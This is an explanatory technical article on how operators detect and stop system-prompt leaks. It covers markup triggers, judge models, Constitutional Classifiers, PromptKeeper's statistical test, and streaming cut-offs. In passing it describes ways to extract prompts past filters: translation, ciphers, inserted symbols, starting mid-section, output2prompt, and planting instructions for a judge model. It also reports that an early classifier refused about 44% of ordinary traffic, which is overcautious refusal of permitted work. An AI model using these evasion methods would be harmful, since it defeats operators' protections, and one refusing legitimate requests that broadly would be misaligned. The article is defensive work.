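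Claude's artifacts later stopped depending on tags in the delivered reply. About 18 months after a June 2024 account of the tags, Ghodrati, in *Reverse Engineering Claude Artifacts*, inspected Claude's network traffic and found no XML tags in the response stream. The model now created artifacts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software sent separately from the reply's text. Ghodrati checked only what reached the browser, so the finding cannot rule out hidden tags on the server.

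### What vendors document

OpenAI, Sarvam AI and Vellum present stop sequences as a way to control the length or format of a reply, with no mention of confidentiality. Vendors that sell leak filters, meanwhile, describe other triggers:

- OpenServ's *Control the content filter* describes a filter, on by default when the company's reasoning feature is active, that replaces a reply with a refusal if it matches protected prompt material. It doesn't explain how the matching works.
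- Guardrails AI (2026) offers a check that compares the reply with the system prompt and allows near misses, much like the text-overlap filters described earlier.
- Mastra's *SystemPromptScrubber* accepts the operator's own regular expressions, which could include tags, but the examples it gives are ordinary phrases.
- Anthropic's advice to filter replies for keywords doesn't mention tags.

None of these vendors documents a stop that uses markup to protect instructions, or gives a catch rate for one. They are open about withholding text other than instructions. For example, AWS's *Extended thinking* explains that users of Claude 4 models on its service see a summary of the model's reasoning but are billed for all of it.

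Some documented checks on user input look for markup. OpenRouter can scan incoming messages for signs of an attack, and Just AI's *Prompt Injection Detection* lists patterns for system and role tags among those signs. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, suggests removing HTML and XML tags from input where the application doesn't expect them. These checks target users who forge tags to make their text look like the operator's instructions, and they do not inspect the model's reply.

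AWS describes a defence against forged tags that comes closer to a leak trigger. The defence adds a random sequence to the tags in each session and instructs the model to follow only the instructions inside them. However, a model may use the tags in its answer and so reveal the sequence to the user. AWS therefore put all the instructions inside a single pair of tags consisting only of the random sequence, and reports that this stopped the model from revealing it. The guide doesn't suggest checking replies for the sequence, but an operator could use it this way as a canary string, although a model can leak the instructions without including the string.

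The lack of documentation is only weak evidence that nobody uses markup triggers to protect prompts. A company has good reason not to publish them, because users would then know what to avoid. Outsiders cannot tell that a tag stopped a reply just by watching it stop, since a network fault, a length limit or a classifier could also stop it. Comparing the same passage with and without the tag, as njpearman did, can show that the tag matters, but not why the company watches for it.

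### Where the signal fails

Without writing any tag, a model can explain that it must refuse refunds after 30 days. Even a word-for-word copy can avoid the trigger if it begins inside the section. When njpearman's replies stalled, having the model start after the blocked passage still gave access to most of the remaining text. A markup trigger therefore mainly catches replies that copy a section from its beginning, including the formatting.

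Tags also appear in many useful replies. Anthropic recommends having Claude put tags in its output so that other software can extract the parts it needs. OpenAI's guide describes models producing entire web applications from one request, and web pages consist largely of tags. General names such as `<instructions>` and `<example>`, which Anthropic uses to illustrate its advice, are especially poor triggers because they also appear when a user asks for help writing a prompt.

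A filter for a shop's assistant that never writes code could reasonably treat any tag as suspicious, but a filter for a programming assistant needs to be limited to invented tag names. Exempting code blocks would spare programmers some false stops, but the model can also copy its system prompt into a code block.

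## Classifiers that judge whether a reply discloses the instructions

Phrase lists, overlap checks and markup triggers match particular characters, so they often miss paraphrases. An output classifier scores the reply instead. The score can reflect the reply's meaning or the probability the model assigned to its words, so a classifier can flag a leak that shares no phrase with the system prompt. But the score can be too high or too low, and the operator has to choose the threshold at which the filter acts.

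An operator can check whether a reply discloses the prompt by asking a second language model, training a classifier to score the reply as it arrives, or running a statistical test on the model's token probabilities.

### Asking a second language model

The easiest classifier to build is a second language model with written directions. It receives the system prompt and the finished reply, and judges whether the reply discloses anything confidential. In a 2025 version of its advice on prompt leaks, Anthropic suggests this method for "more nuanced leaks" than keyword filters can find.

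Anthropic's 2024 guide *Content moderation* gives an example in which a second copy of Claude reads a prompt and a reply, then judges whether the reply leaks or violates the prompt. The prompt asks for an article and tells the model never to mention two keywords or discuss its creator. The reply says that the article avoids the two keywords, names both, and adds that Anthropic created the model. A keyword search would find the two words, but it would also need a list of company names to catch the mention of Anthropic.

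The sample code flags a reply only if one line of the second model's answer is exactly "Y". If the model answers "Yes" or "Y." instead, the reply goes through. An operator who copies this design should probably treat any unexpected answer as a reason to block.

The second model's directions also need to specify which parts of the prompt are confidential. If they say only that the prompt is secret, the model may flag a shop's assistant for telling a customer that refunds end after 30 days. A user who can get the assistant to repeat chosen text may also get past the check by including instructions to the second model in that text. The check takes a fair amount of compute, since the second model has to process the system prompt as well as every reply.

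### Training a classifier to score partial replies

A trained classifier can be smaller and can score a reply while the model is still writing it. The fullest published account is *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at Anthropic, wanted to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The results therefore cover harmful content, not prompt leaks, but the method could apply to both.

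The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used the list to generate example requests and replies, which the team then translated, paraphrased and disguised. This variety should help the classifier recognise the same content in different words. A leak classifier would need examples of replies that disclose the prompt and replies that merely follow it. It would also need new examples whenever the prompt changed, unless it received the current prompt along with each reply.

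The output classifier is a language model with an extra output. After each token of the reply, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the software stops the stream if the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises this quantity:

λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t), summed over every token position t

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows when an estimate is confidently wrong. L_NTP is the usual penalty for poor next-token prediction, which the researchers kept to stabilise training, and λ is its weight. During training, they gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest estimate so far in the reply. This matches how the filter works, because later tokens cannot reverse a decision to stop a reply.

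Paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the first version, and none of their 113 reports contained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, it was far too strict and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreaks (requests designed to get around a model's safeguards) of kinds left out of the training data, while Claude without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

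These figures are for an input classifier and an output classifier working together. In a separate comparison on a sample of the testers' requests, about 14% of attacks succeeded against Claude alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both. This suggests that the output classifier stopped roughly three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the simpler design, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written directions as the classifier. They tried three versions, and the trained pair of classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of them, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. An operator with one small application may still prefer written directions because they take only minutes to change.

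The nearest equivalent for prompt leaks is a small language model in AdvGuard, a detector by Nayan and colleagues. The model is trained to recognise extraction requests in user messages. Like any input check, it cannot detect whether a reply has leaked the instructions.

### Reading the question with the reply

A classifier that sees only the reply can miss a disclosure that depends on the question. The reply "Yes" is harmless by itself, but it reveals something if the user has just asked whether the secret codename is a bird.

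*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Testers had told the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, and the output classifier couldn't decode the reply because it couldn't see the request. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the conversation. It cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair.

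The paper describes putting a linear probe in front of the classifier to reduce computation. The probe multiplies the guarded model's activations, the numbers that model computes anyway as it processes each token, by learned weights and adds up the results. In the paper's example, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. An operator who rents a model through an API normally can't read its activations, so this design mainly suits the company that runs the model.

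A harmful and a harmless reply may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on those shared words. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, to keep one odd token from triggering a stop. A leak classifier would also have to handle shared openings such as "Here is how I work", which could introduce either a recital of the prompt or a helpful explanation.

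In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier and the software combines the two scores. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. A serious weakness is an attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
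|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses 3.5% of the compute the earlier classifiers used, not 3.5% of the compute needed to run Claude. Testers found one weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000, so the last three rows are too close to rank. The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so much of the improvement came before they added the probe.

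None of these rates measures how well a classifier would catch prompt leaks. The forbidden information about weapons is the same for every customer, so a company can train one classifier for all of them, but each operator has a different secret. The testers also had to extract detailed answers to many questions, whereas a leak can be a single word. False stops would probably be more common too, because few ordinary conversations involve anything close to nerve agents, while a shop's AI assistant regularly discusses the contents of its instructions.

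### What a developer receives from Anthropic

Anthropic runs streaming classifiers on its commercial service. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes, the stream ends with the stop reason `refusal`. The response still has an HTTP success code, so a developer who monitors only errors won't notice the refusal. The application has to remove or rephrase the refused message, or clear the conversation, because Claude will otherwise keep refusing.

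In September 2025 Anthropic sent no explanation with the refusal, and developers had to write their own message for the user. The response now contains a `stop_details` object with a category and a readable explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories:

| Category | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| `cyber` | Possible help with malware or other cyber harm |
| `bio` | Possible help with biological harm |
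| `frontier_llm` | Possible help with developing competing AI models |
| `reasoning_extraction` | A request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in the reply |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy |

The category can also be null when a refusal fits none of the named categories. A refusal may come before any text or partway through a reply, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial text. Developers can have another Claude model retry the request automatically, but Anthropic recommends no substitute model for `reasoning_extraction` refusals and advises changing the prompt instead.

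The `reasoning_extraction` category protects the model's internal reasoning, which the model generates while it works on a request, rather than the system prompt, which the operator writes. The system prompt can itself trigger the category, for example by telling the model to fill in a reasoning section before each answer. A model may quote its instructions while reasoning, so the classifier might occasionally stop a prompt leak by accident. But none of the five categories covers disclosure of an operator's system prompt, so an operator who wants that protection has to add a separate check.

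Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output only in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories. It says it measures few false positives in these categories but doesn't publish the rates.

### PromptKeeper's statistical test

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, designed a classifier specifically for prompt leaks. PromptKeeper doesn't compare the reply's wording with the system prompt or ask a second model what the reply means. It uses the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote the reply. Let p be the system prompt, q the user's query and r the reply. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

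- H₀: I(r; p) > 0, so the reply carries information about the system prompt
- H₁: I(r; p) = 0, so the reply carries none

The mutual information I measures how much one text reveals about another. Almost any useful reply carries some information about the system prompt, since the prompt exists to shape replies. Jiang and colleagues accept this and use zero leakage only as a reference point. In practice, the test checks whether a reply looks more like a known leak or like something the model would write without the prompt.

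The null hypothesis, H₀, is that a leak occurred, whereas statisticians usually take "nothing happened" as H₀. The significance level α, which the operator chooses, therefore limits the share of leaks that the test wrongly clears. At α = 0.05, the test should miss at most 5% of leaks, but α does not limit how often it stops replies that leak nothing.

The test statistic is the reply's mean log-likelihood:

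M = (1/n) · Σ log Pr(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), summed over the reply's n tokens

The paper divides by n − 1, which makes little difference in a long reply. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.4 adds about −0.92. A model that copies text from its context can usually predict the next token confidently, so M should be close to zero for a copied prompt.

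Before deployment, the operator collects two sets of replies. The model writes one set without the system prompt, in answer to a request unrelated to the prompt. It writes the other with the prompt, in answer to a request based on a standard extraction request in many languages. The operator calculates M for every reply and fits a normal distribution to each set of values.

For each new reply, the filter divides the height of the leak curve at the reply's M by the height of the no-leak curve at the same point. If this ratio is below a cutoff c, the filter sends the reply to the user. The operator sets c so that a leaking reply's ratio falls below it with probability α.

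Suppose, with invented numbers, that M averages −0.3 for leaking replies and −0.6 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both sets. The ratio test then amounts to a cutoff on M:

| α (leaks missed) | Replies flagged when M is above | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.53 | 25% |
| 5% | −0.46 | 8.8% |
| 50% | −0.30 | 0.1% |

A smaller α makes the filter stricter, and how many false stops this causes depends on how far the curves overlap.

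The PromptKeeper paper cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that when two distributions are known exactly, no test detects more at a given α than a likelihood-ratio test. PromptKeeper reduces a whole reply to one number and estimates both distributions from samples, so neither the optimality nor the 5% limit is guaranteed. The limit could fail badly for leaks unlike those in the calibration set. A model that explains its instructions in its own words can phrase each sentence in many ways, so the reply's M may look like that of an ordinary reply.

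### Replacing the reply without revealing the detection

Most filters replace a leaking reply with a refusal, but the refusal itself can reveal the secret. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. They had the model repeat sentences stating limits between 20 and 200 words. A version of PromptKeeper that returned nothing when it detected a leak withheld only the replies stating limits near 100, so a user could work out the limit from the missing replies.

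The full version of PromptKeeper instead discards the reply and has the model answer the query again with a dummy prompt. This prompt has about the same length and language as the real one but contains only generic instructions. The model drafted it, and the researchers adjusted its length by hand. With this defence, the email assistant repeated every guess, including the right one. PromptKeeper can also work on a streamed reply by testing the text so far and switching to the dummy prompt partway through.

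The second answer requires extra computation only when the filter flags a reply, but it follows none of the operator's rules. After a false stop, a shop's assistant might promise a refund that it should have declined under the real prompt. A user who knows the assistant's normal tone might also notice the change, although the researchers describe the new reply as indistinguishable from an ordinary one.

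### How well PromptKeeper worked

The researchers tested PromptKeeper with α = 0.05 on two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 16 extraction requests, some of which asked for a translation of the prompt. They also ran output2prompt, an attack that collects 64 answers to ordinary questions about the assistant and feeds them to a separate model trained to reconstruct the prompt.

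The next table gives results for 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words the attacker's result shares with the real prompt. The "no system prompt" row gives the attacker's score when there is nothing to leak. This score is above zero because any two English texts share some words.

| Defence | Llama, extraction requests | Llama, ordinary questions | Mistral, extraction requests | Mistral, ordinary questions |
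|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| Input filter that rewrites suspicious queries | 48.8 | 31.9 | 52.4 | 33.5 |
| Added instruction not to disclose | 55.6 | 31.5 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
| Regeneration after a similarity check | 25.7 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 33.8 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| No system prompt | 12.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |

PromptKeeper reduced the attacker's success with extraction requests almost to the level seen with no prompt to steal. It worked less well against ordinary questions, where the attacker kept about 22% of its advantage over that level for Llama and 40% for Mistral. This fits OWASP's point that users can infer many of the rules from how an assistant behaves.

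The similarity check in the fourth row compares the reply's meaning with the prompt's. It used a model trained mainly on English, and the researchers say it missed leaks in other languages. A better multilingual model might narrow the gap with PromptKeeper, so the comparison doesn't show whether a test based on probabilities works better than one based on meaning. The results for two other sets of prompts were similar.

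To check that the assistant remained useful, the team had GPT-4 rate how well its replies followed the system prompt. PromptKeeper balanced protection and usefulness better than the other defences, and raising α improved the ratings but slightly weakened protection. These ratings don't show how often the filter replaced a harmless reply. In independent tests, Yang and colleagues found that PromptKeeper's protection reduced usability.

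### Who can run the test

PromptKeeper needs the log-probability of every token in the reply, given the system prompt and the query. The serving software already calculates these, so a company that hosts its own model can run the test with almost no extra computation. An operator who rents a closed model may not be able to run it at all. Jiang and colleagues used only open models for this reason, noting that OpenAI's service at the time returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. They suggest estimating the missing values with a substitute model, but they didn't test this.

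The two curves also apply to only one system prompt. An application that switches between a few fixed prompts can prepare a pair of curves for each. If it assembles a new prompt for every request, it would have to collect and score sample replies before it could check the real one, which would take far more computation than the check. The researchers propose using a smaller model to reduce computation in this case too, but they say further work is needed to establish whether its probabilities would separate leaks from harmless replies in the same way.

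## Stopping a reply that is already being streamed

An output filter has to process part of a leak before it can recognise the leak. A phrase blocklist needs the whole phrase, and a classifier may need several sentences. If the service streams the reply, the user may already be reading that text while the filter checks it. The service can withhold more of a leak by delaying the text longer, but then the user waits longer for the reply to appear.

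NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports response times for NeMo Guardrails, the company's software for checking what goes into and comes out of a model. In a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first text arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The slowest reply without streaming took 7.4 seconds. The streaming test used a setting that sends text before checking it, so it doesn't show how quickly a service can respond if it checks first.

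An operator can check the complete reply before sending any of it, check it in chunks, or send the text immediately and retract it if a check fails. The table compares these methods for a 4,000-character reply, assuming that the model writes 320 characters (roughly 80 tokens) a second, each check takes half a second, and the filter catches the leak.

| Method | Added wait for the first text | What the user receives of the leak |
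|---|---|---|
| Check the complete reply | 13 seconds | Nothing |
| Check chunks of 800 characters | 3 seconds | Any part in a chunk that passed |
| Check while sending | None | The text the filter needed to recognise the leak, plus about 160 characters |

### Checking the complete reply

A security service from F5 collects the model's full reply even when the application requests streaming, then returns it in one message. The user sees nothing until that message arrives.

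This method works with any kind of filter, including one that measures what share of the system prompt appears in the reply. It suits short answers, since a 300-character reply would take only about 1.4 seconds at the speeds above. It also suits emails and reports, which nobody watches being written. Most operators would probably find the delay unacceptable for long replies in a chat window.

### Holding back the latest text

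A hold-back buffer is the most recent part of a streamed reply, which the service withholds from the user until it has checked the text. A phrase blocklist needs a buffer one character shorter than its longest phrase. If that phrase has 40 characters, the filter can't confirm a match until the model writes the last one, so the service must be able to hold back the first 39. Without a buffer, a service that checked every character before sending it would still deliver those 39, which is nearly as bad as delivering the whole phrase.

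At 320 characters a second, holding back 39 characters delays the text by about 0.12 seconds. The delay occurs once, at the start, and the text then arrives at its normal speed.

Serving software already holds back text to check for stop sequences. According to *Source code for vllm.sampling_params*, from the nm-vllm version of the open-source serving program vLLM, the program holds back one character fewer than the length of the longest stop sequence until the reply ends. It holds back nothing if the operator has asked for the stop sequence to appear in the reply. That option is off by default in current vLLM, and operators who use stop sequences against leaks should leave it off.

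A filter that normalises text, for example by ignoring line breaks and repeated spaces, needs a longer buffer. A 40-character phrase might occupy 60 characters of the raw reply, and a buffer of 39 raw characters would release the first 20 before the filter found the match. The service should therefore measure the buffer in characters after normalisation.

A buffer can also allow for a slow check. If a check takes half a second, the model writes another 160 characters before it finishes, so the service would have to hold back about 199 characters to withhold the whole phrase. This delays the text by about 0.6 seconds, which many users would hardly notice. But the service has to start new checks before earlier ones finish, or it will fall behind the model.

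No fixed buffer is long enough for a filter that requires several matches. If the second match comes 500 words after the first, the service will have released the first long before the filter stops the reply.

### Checking in chunks

Some services collect a larger piece of the reply, check it and release it all at once. This is the default for both Amazon's guardrails and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls it synchronous mode.

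NeMo Guardrails can work this way too. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk size of 200 tokens, and each check also reads the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. Any passage of up to 51 tokens is therefore read whole in at least one check, even if it crosses a chunk boundary.

The overlap helps the filter detect a leak, but it doesn't recover text that the service has already sent. Suppose a confidential sentence has 15 tokens at the end of one chunk and five at the start of the next. The first check covers only part of the sentence and may pass it. The second covers all 20 tokens and blocks the new chunk, but the user already has three-quarters of the sentence. The service could prevent this by holding back the last 50 tokens of each chunk until the next check.

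Smaller chunks reach the user sooner, but NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that chunks of 128 tokens can miss violations that cross a chunk boundary. Smaller chunks also require more checks. A 1,000-token reply needs five checks with 200-token chunks and 20 with 50-token chunks. If a second language model rereads a 3,500-token system prompt at every check, it processes 17,500 prompt tokens with the larger chunks and 70,000 with the smaller ones, unless it can reuse its earlier computation.

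It is harder to say how much text a classifier needs. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) offers some evidence, though for harmful content, not prompt leaks. The researchers built a dataset of 29,000 requests and replies, labelled at the token level, and used it to train a monitor that judges unfinished replies. They report that the monitor saw the first 18% of the tokens on average and performed comparably ("95%+") to detectors that read the complete reply. Detectors designed for complete replies tend to stop harmful ones later because they are worse at judging fragments.

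If a leak classifier did equally well when a model recited a 2,000-word system prompt, it would still need about 360 words before it could stop the reply. Dangerous instructions may be useless when cut off after 18%, but 360 words of a system prompt can contain several complete rules. Such a classifier protects most of a long prompt much better than it protects any particular sentence near the beginning.

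### Sending first and checking alongside

In asynchronous filtering, the service sends text to the user as the model writes it and runs the filter in parallel. The filter can therefore stop the stream only after the user has received some of the text it flags. If the filter takes half a second to check text and the service sends 320 characters a second, the user receives about 160 characters during the check, enough for three rules the length of "Offer refunds only within 30 days of delivery."

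Those 160 characters are in addition to the text the filter needed to recognise the leak. If the filter runs only once every 200 characters, up to 200 more can go out before the check starts.

Microsoft gives a looser limit for its asynchronous filter on Azure, guaranteeing a signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a newer guide, gives the same figure. At 320 characters a second, 1,000 characters take about 3.1 seconds to stream, and they could hold 21 rules the length of the refund rule. In Microsoft's sample of a blocked reply to a request for song lyrics, the flagged stretch runs from character 65 to character 1,056, almost the full 1,000 characters.

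The lyrics triggered a classifier for copyrighted text, but Microsoft says the asynchronous mode supports any filter setting a customer defines. An operator who puts phrases from the system prompt on a custom blocklist should therefore allow for the same delay.

Microsoft first offered the asynchronous filter as a preview to approved customers and now offers it to everyone. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. The asynchronous mode is for applications, such as internal development tools, that need speed and can remove text they have already displayed.

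Developers have a strong incentive to choose speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a software toolkit, describes Azure's streaming as slow and in "big chunks", and says users have suggested switching to the asynchronous filter. After that switch, text is no longer checked before it is delivered.

When streaming and output checks are both on, NeMo Guardrails by default sends each chunk to the user before checking it. A 200-token chunk is roughly 800 characters. NVIDIA leaves it to the application to handle text the user has already received.

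Some remedies are unavailable once the text has been sent. Amazon's guardrails can normally mask sensitive information, but in asynchronous mode they can only block the chunks that follow.

### A retraction in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A filter sometimes stops a reply after the user has already seen part of it. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger saw Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, begin printing its system prompt and then stop. An error message replaced the text, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Generated Images Accessible Without Authentication*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

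This fits a filter that runs while the reply is being delivered, but a filter that checks each chunk before sending it could look much the same if the early chunks passed and a later one failed. The observation shows that the product retracted a leak at least once, but not how often or what triggered it.

### ISMS Copilot's redaction

Better ISMS's *SSE Redaction* (2026) describes a retraction system in more detail. Better ISMS makes ISMS Copilot, an assistant for people who work with information security standards. The assistant streams its replies as server-sent events (SSE), a web format in which a server sends a browser one small message after another. The company's defence has four stages:

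1. Before any conversation, the developers choose distinctive phrases, or "fingerprints", from different sections of the system prompt.
2. As the reply streams, a guard collects the text and searches it for fingerprints each time a set number of characters has arrived.
3. If the guard finds enough of them, it raises an error that should stop the stream.
4. The server tells the browser to replace the displayed text with a refusal, and replaces the copy in its own database.

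The third stage failed in the live service. The guard ran inside a block of code meant to handle malformed data, so when the guard raised an error, that code logged a parsing problem and carried on. The logs showed that the guard detected the leak repeatedly, but the user still received the full system prompt, which the server then saved to the database.

The company's tests had missed the fault because they ran in Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, which let the error through. The live service ran in Deno, which did not. The fix took one line of code. Operators of similar systems should test what reaches the browser in the live environment, because a log entry proves only that the filter detected something.

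Better ISMS acknowledges that a user sees a few seconds of the leak before it disappears, and that a one-sentence leak contains too few fingerprints to trigger the guard. It argues that the text seen in that time is too incomplete to be reliable. That seems optimistic, because at 320 characters a second a user sees 960 characters in three seconds, and a user who tries again may see a different part of the prompt.

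The company also describes fingerprints as robust against paraphrasing because, it says, a leaking model rarely paraphrases. That assumption fails for some models. For example, GPT-5-mini seldom copied its prompt verbatim in Jawad and Brunel's tests. Better ISMS says 99.99% of conversations stream without interruption, but it publishes no data to support this figure and no catch rate.

### SERV's filter and the routes it covers

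OpenServ's leak filter is part of SERV, a service that passes an application's requests to models from several companies and can add its own reasoning prompt. According to OpenServ's current documentation, the filter checks the answer as it arrives, so it can replace leaked text with a refusal or stop a stream and end it with a refusal.

SERV accepts requests through three endpoints, web addresses that each expect a particular format. The filter runs on Chat Completions and Responses but not on Messages, so an application that switched to Messages would lose the filter even if it kept the same model and prompt.

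The filter also protects less than its earlier documentation suggested. An older version of OpenServ's page described protection for the application's system prompt, with a check after the model had finished. The current page describes protection only for the reasoning prompt that SERV generates. OpenServ's *Changelog* (2026) called it a "system-prompt content filter" in July and lists no later change to what it protects, so the company may have changed the software or just corrected the description. An operator who adopted SERV to protect their own instructions should test whether it does.

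Including a specially named tool in a request turns the filter off, and SERV removes that tool before passing the request to the model. OpenServ intends this for debugging and for applications meant to explain their instructions. The operator's server should build the list of tools itself, because a user who could add to the list could turn off the filter.

SERV's filter also checks tool-call arguments, the values that a model passes to other software. Suppose a shop's assistant opens a support ticket and copies the refund rule into its description. The customer can read the rule there, even though the chat reply contains only "I've opened a ticket for you." A filter that checks only the chat text would miss this leak.

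The service can usually hold back tool-call arguments without annoying anyone, because the software that receives them can't use them until they are complete. The filter should decode the arguments before checking them. They normally arrive as JSON, a text format that can write line breaks and accented letters as codes, and those codes can prevent a match.

When SERV blocks a tool call on a Responses request that isn't streaming, it returns empty arguments and the status "incomplete". The application has to check the status before running the tool. Otherwise it might, for example, run a search with no search terms and return every record.

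Some applications don't make this kind of check. According to an issue report on Good First Issue, a site that lists open programming tasks, ByteDance's AI agent software DeerFlow looked only at whether a reply contained tool calls. If a provider's content filter had cut off the reply, DeerFlow still ran the calls, although their arguments might be incomplete.

### After the stop

Leaked text has already reached the user by the time it is replaced on the screen. A user can record the incoming data, just as Ghodrati inspected Claude's network traffic. A program that reads the stream directly can ignore the instruction to replace the text. If the connection drops before that instruction arrives, the leaked text stays on the screen.

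The application also has to detect the stop. NeMo Guardrails reports a blocked chunk by sending an error message inside the stream. NVIDIA's sample code prints the text as it arrives and has only a comment where the developer should add a check for this error. A developer who copied the code unchanged would leave the partial leak on display. Applications built on Claude likewise have to check for the `refusal` stop reason.

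Next, the application should remove the partial reply from the conversation history. If the history still contains half of a recited prompt, the model may carry on from there when the user asks it to continue. A filter that checks only the new text could then miss a phrase that began in the previous reply.

The simplest repair is to replace the partial reply in the conversation history with the refusal that the user saw. The request that caused the leak may also need to be removed, since it can cause another. Anthropic's sample code for handling refusals clears the entire history. This is safe, but a customer halfway through a complaint would have to explain everything again, so removing only the last exchange is often better.

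The leaked text also needs to be removed from the server's stored copy of the reply. Better ISMS points out that a leak left in the database can reappear through an export or the conversation history. An operator may still want to keep the original reply to investigate whether the stop was justified. Because the original contains part of the system prompt, it should be kept in a restricted log that the chat application cannot read.

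## Leaks that avoid the wording of the instructions

Even a service that can cut off a stream quickly needs its filter to recognise the leak first. A translated or encoded copy of the system prompt can get past a text-overlap filter. Users can also learn about the prompt from a series of harmless answers, or from seeing that the filter stopped a reply.

### The five-word filter in 2023

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* tested the five-word filter against both plain and transformed leaks. The test prompts came from three collections:

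- Unnatural Instructions: 500 task instructions written by a language model
- ShareGPT: opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and then shared (the paper gives the number as 200, but its percentages fit 500)
- Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts: 153 descriptions of a role for the model to play, such as a food critic

The researchers sent most models 105 extraction requests for each prompt, and GPT-4 only 15 to save money. A small trained model then compared the replies and picked the one most likely to be genuine. An extraction succeeded if the chosen text g contained at least 90% of the tokens of the prompt p in the right order, with gaps allowed:

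|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order.

Without a filter, the average success rate across the three collections ranged from 68% to 95% among the 11 models. The next test added a filter that blanked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. Success fell to 0% on Vicuna-13B (a small open model), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the requests asked for verbatim copies.

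Next, the researchers asked for transformed copies. Some requests had the model insert extra symbols into the text, and others had it apply a simple cipher. They reversed the change before scoring the result. They report this test for three other models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters. The table shows the success rate without a filter, then the rate for transformed requests with the filter on.

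| Model | Unnatural Instructions | ShareGPT | Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6% → 0% | 72.4% → 0.2% | 77.8% → 0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 97.8% → 34.8% | 85.4% → 24.4% | 97.4% → 46.4% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 99.8% → 79.8% | 91.8% → 69.2% | 94.1% → 68.0% |

The models that followed instructions better were more exposed, because the attacker can recover the original prompt only if the model applies the change accurately throughout. Alpaca-7B almost never managed this. Even Llama-2-chat-70B couldn't apply the cipher reliably, and most of the successful leaks used inserted symbols. An operator can't easily remove the ability to transform text, since an assistant also needs it to translate a letter or put a list into a table.

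There were only three models, and they differ in training as well as size. The first test also used different models from the second, so the results don't show how much of the original success rate returned for any one model. The filter may also have been weaker than necessary. If the inserted symbols were punctuation, stripping punctuation before matching would have undone much of the disguise.

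The researchers also tried translation on commercial assistants. Bing Chat did not reveal its rules in English but did in another language, and the researchers suspected that a filter was blocking verbatim copies. They also extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and compared it with a version that an Anthropic employee had made public. The extracted text was close to the public version but lacked three sentences and had one extra. Because these differences were the same in every language, the researchers thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in the meantime.

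### Tests on newer models

All the models in that experiment are now several generations old. The closest later test with a filter is Jawad and Brunel's from 2025. The filter did little against requests for a reply in a particular language.

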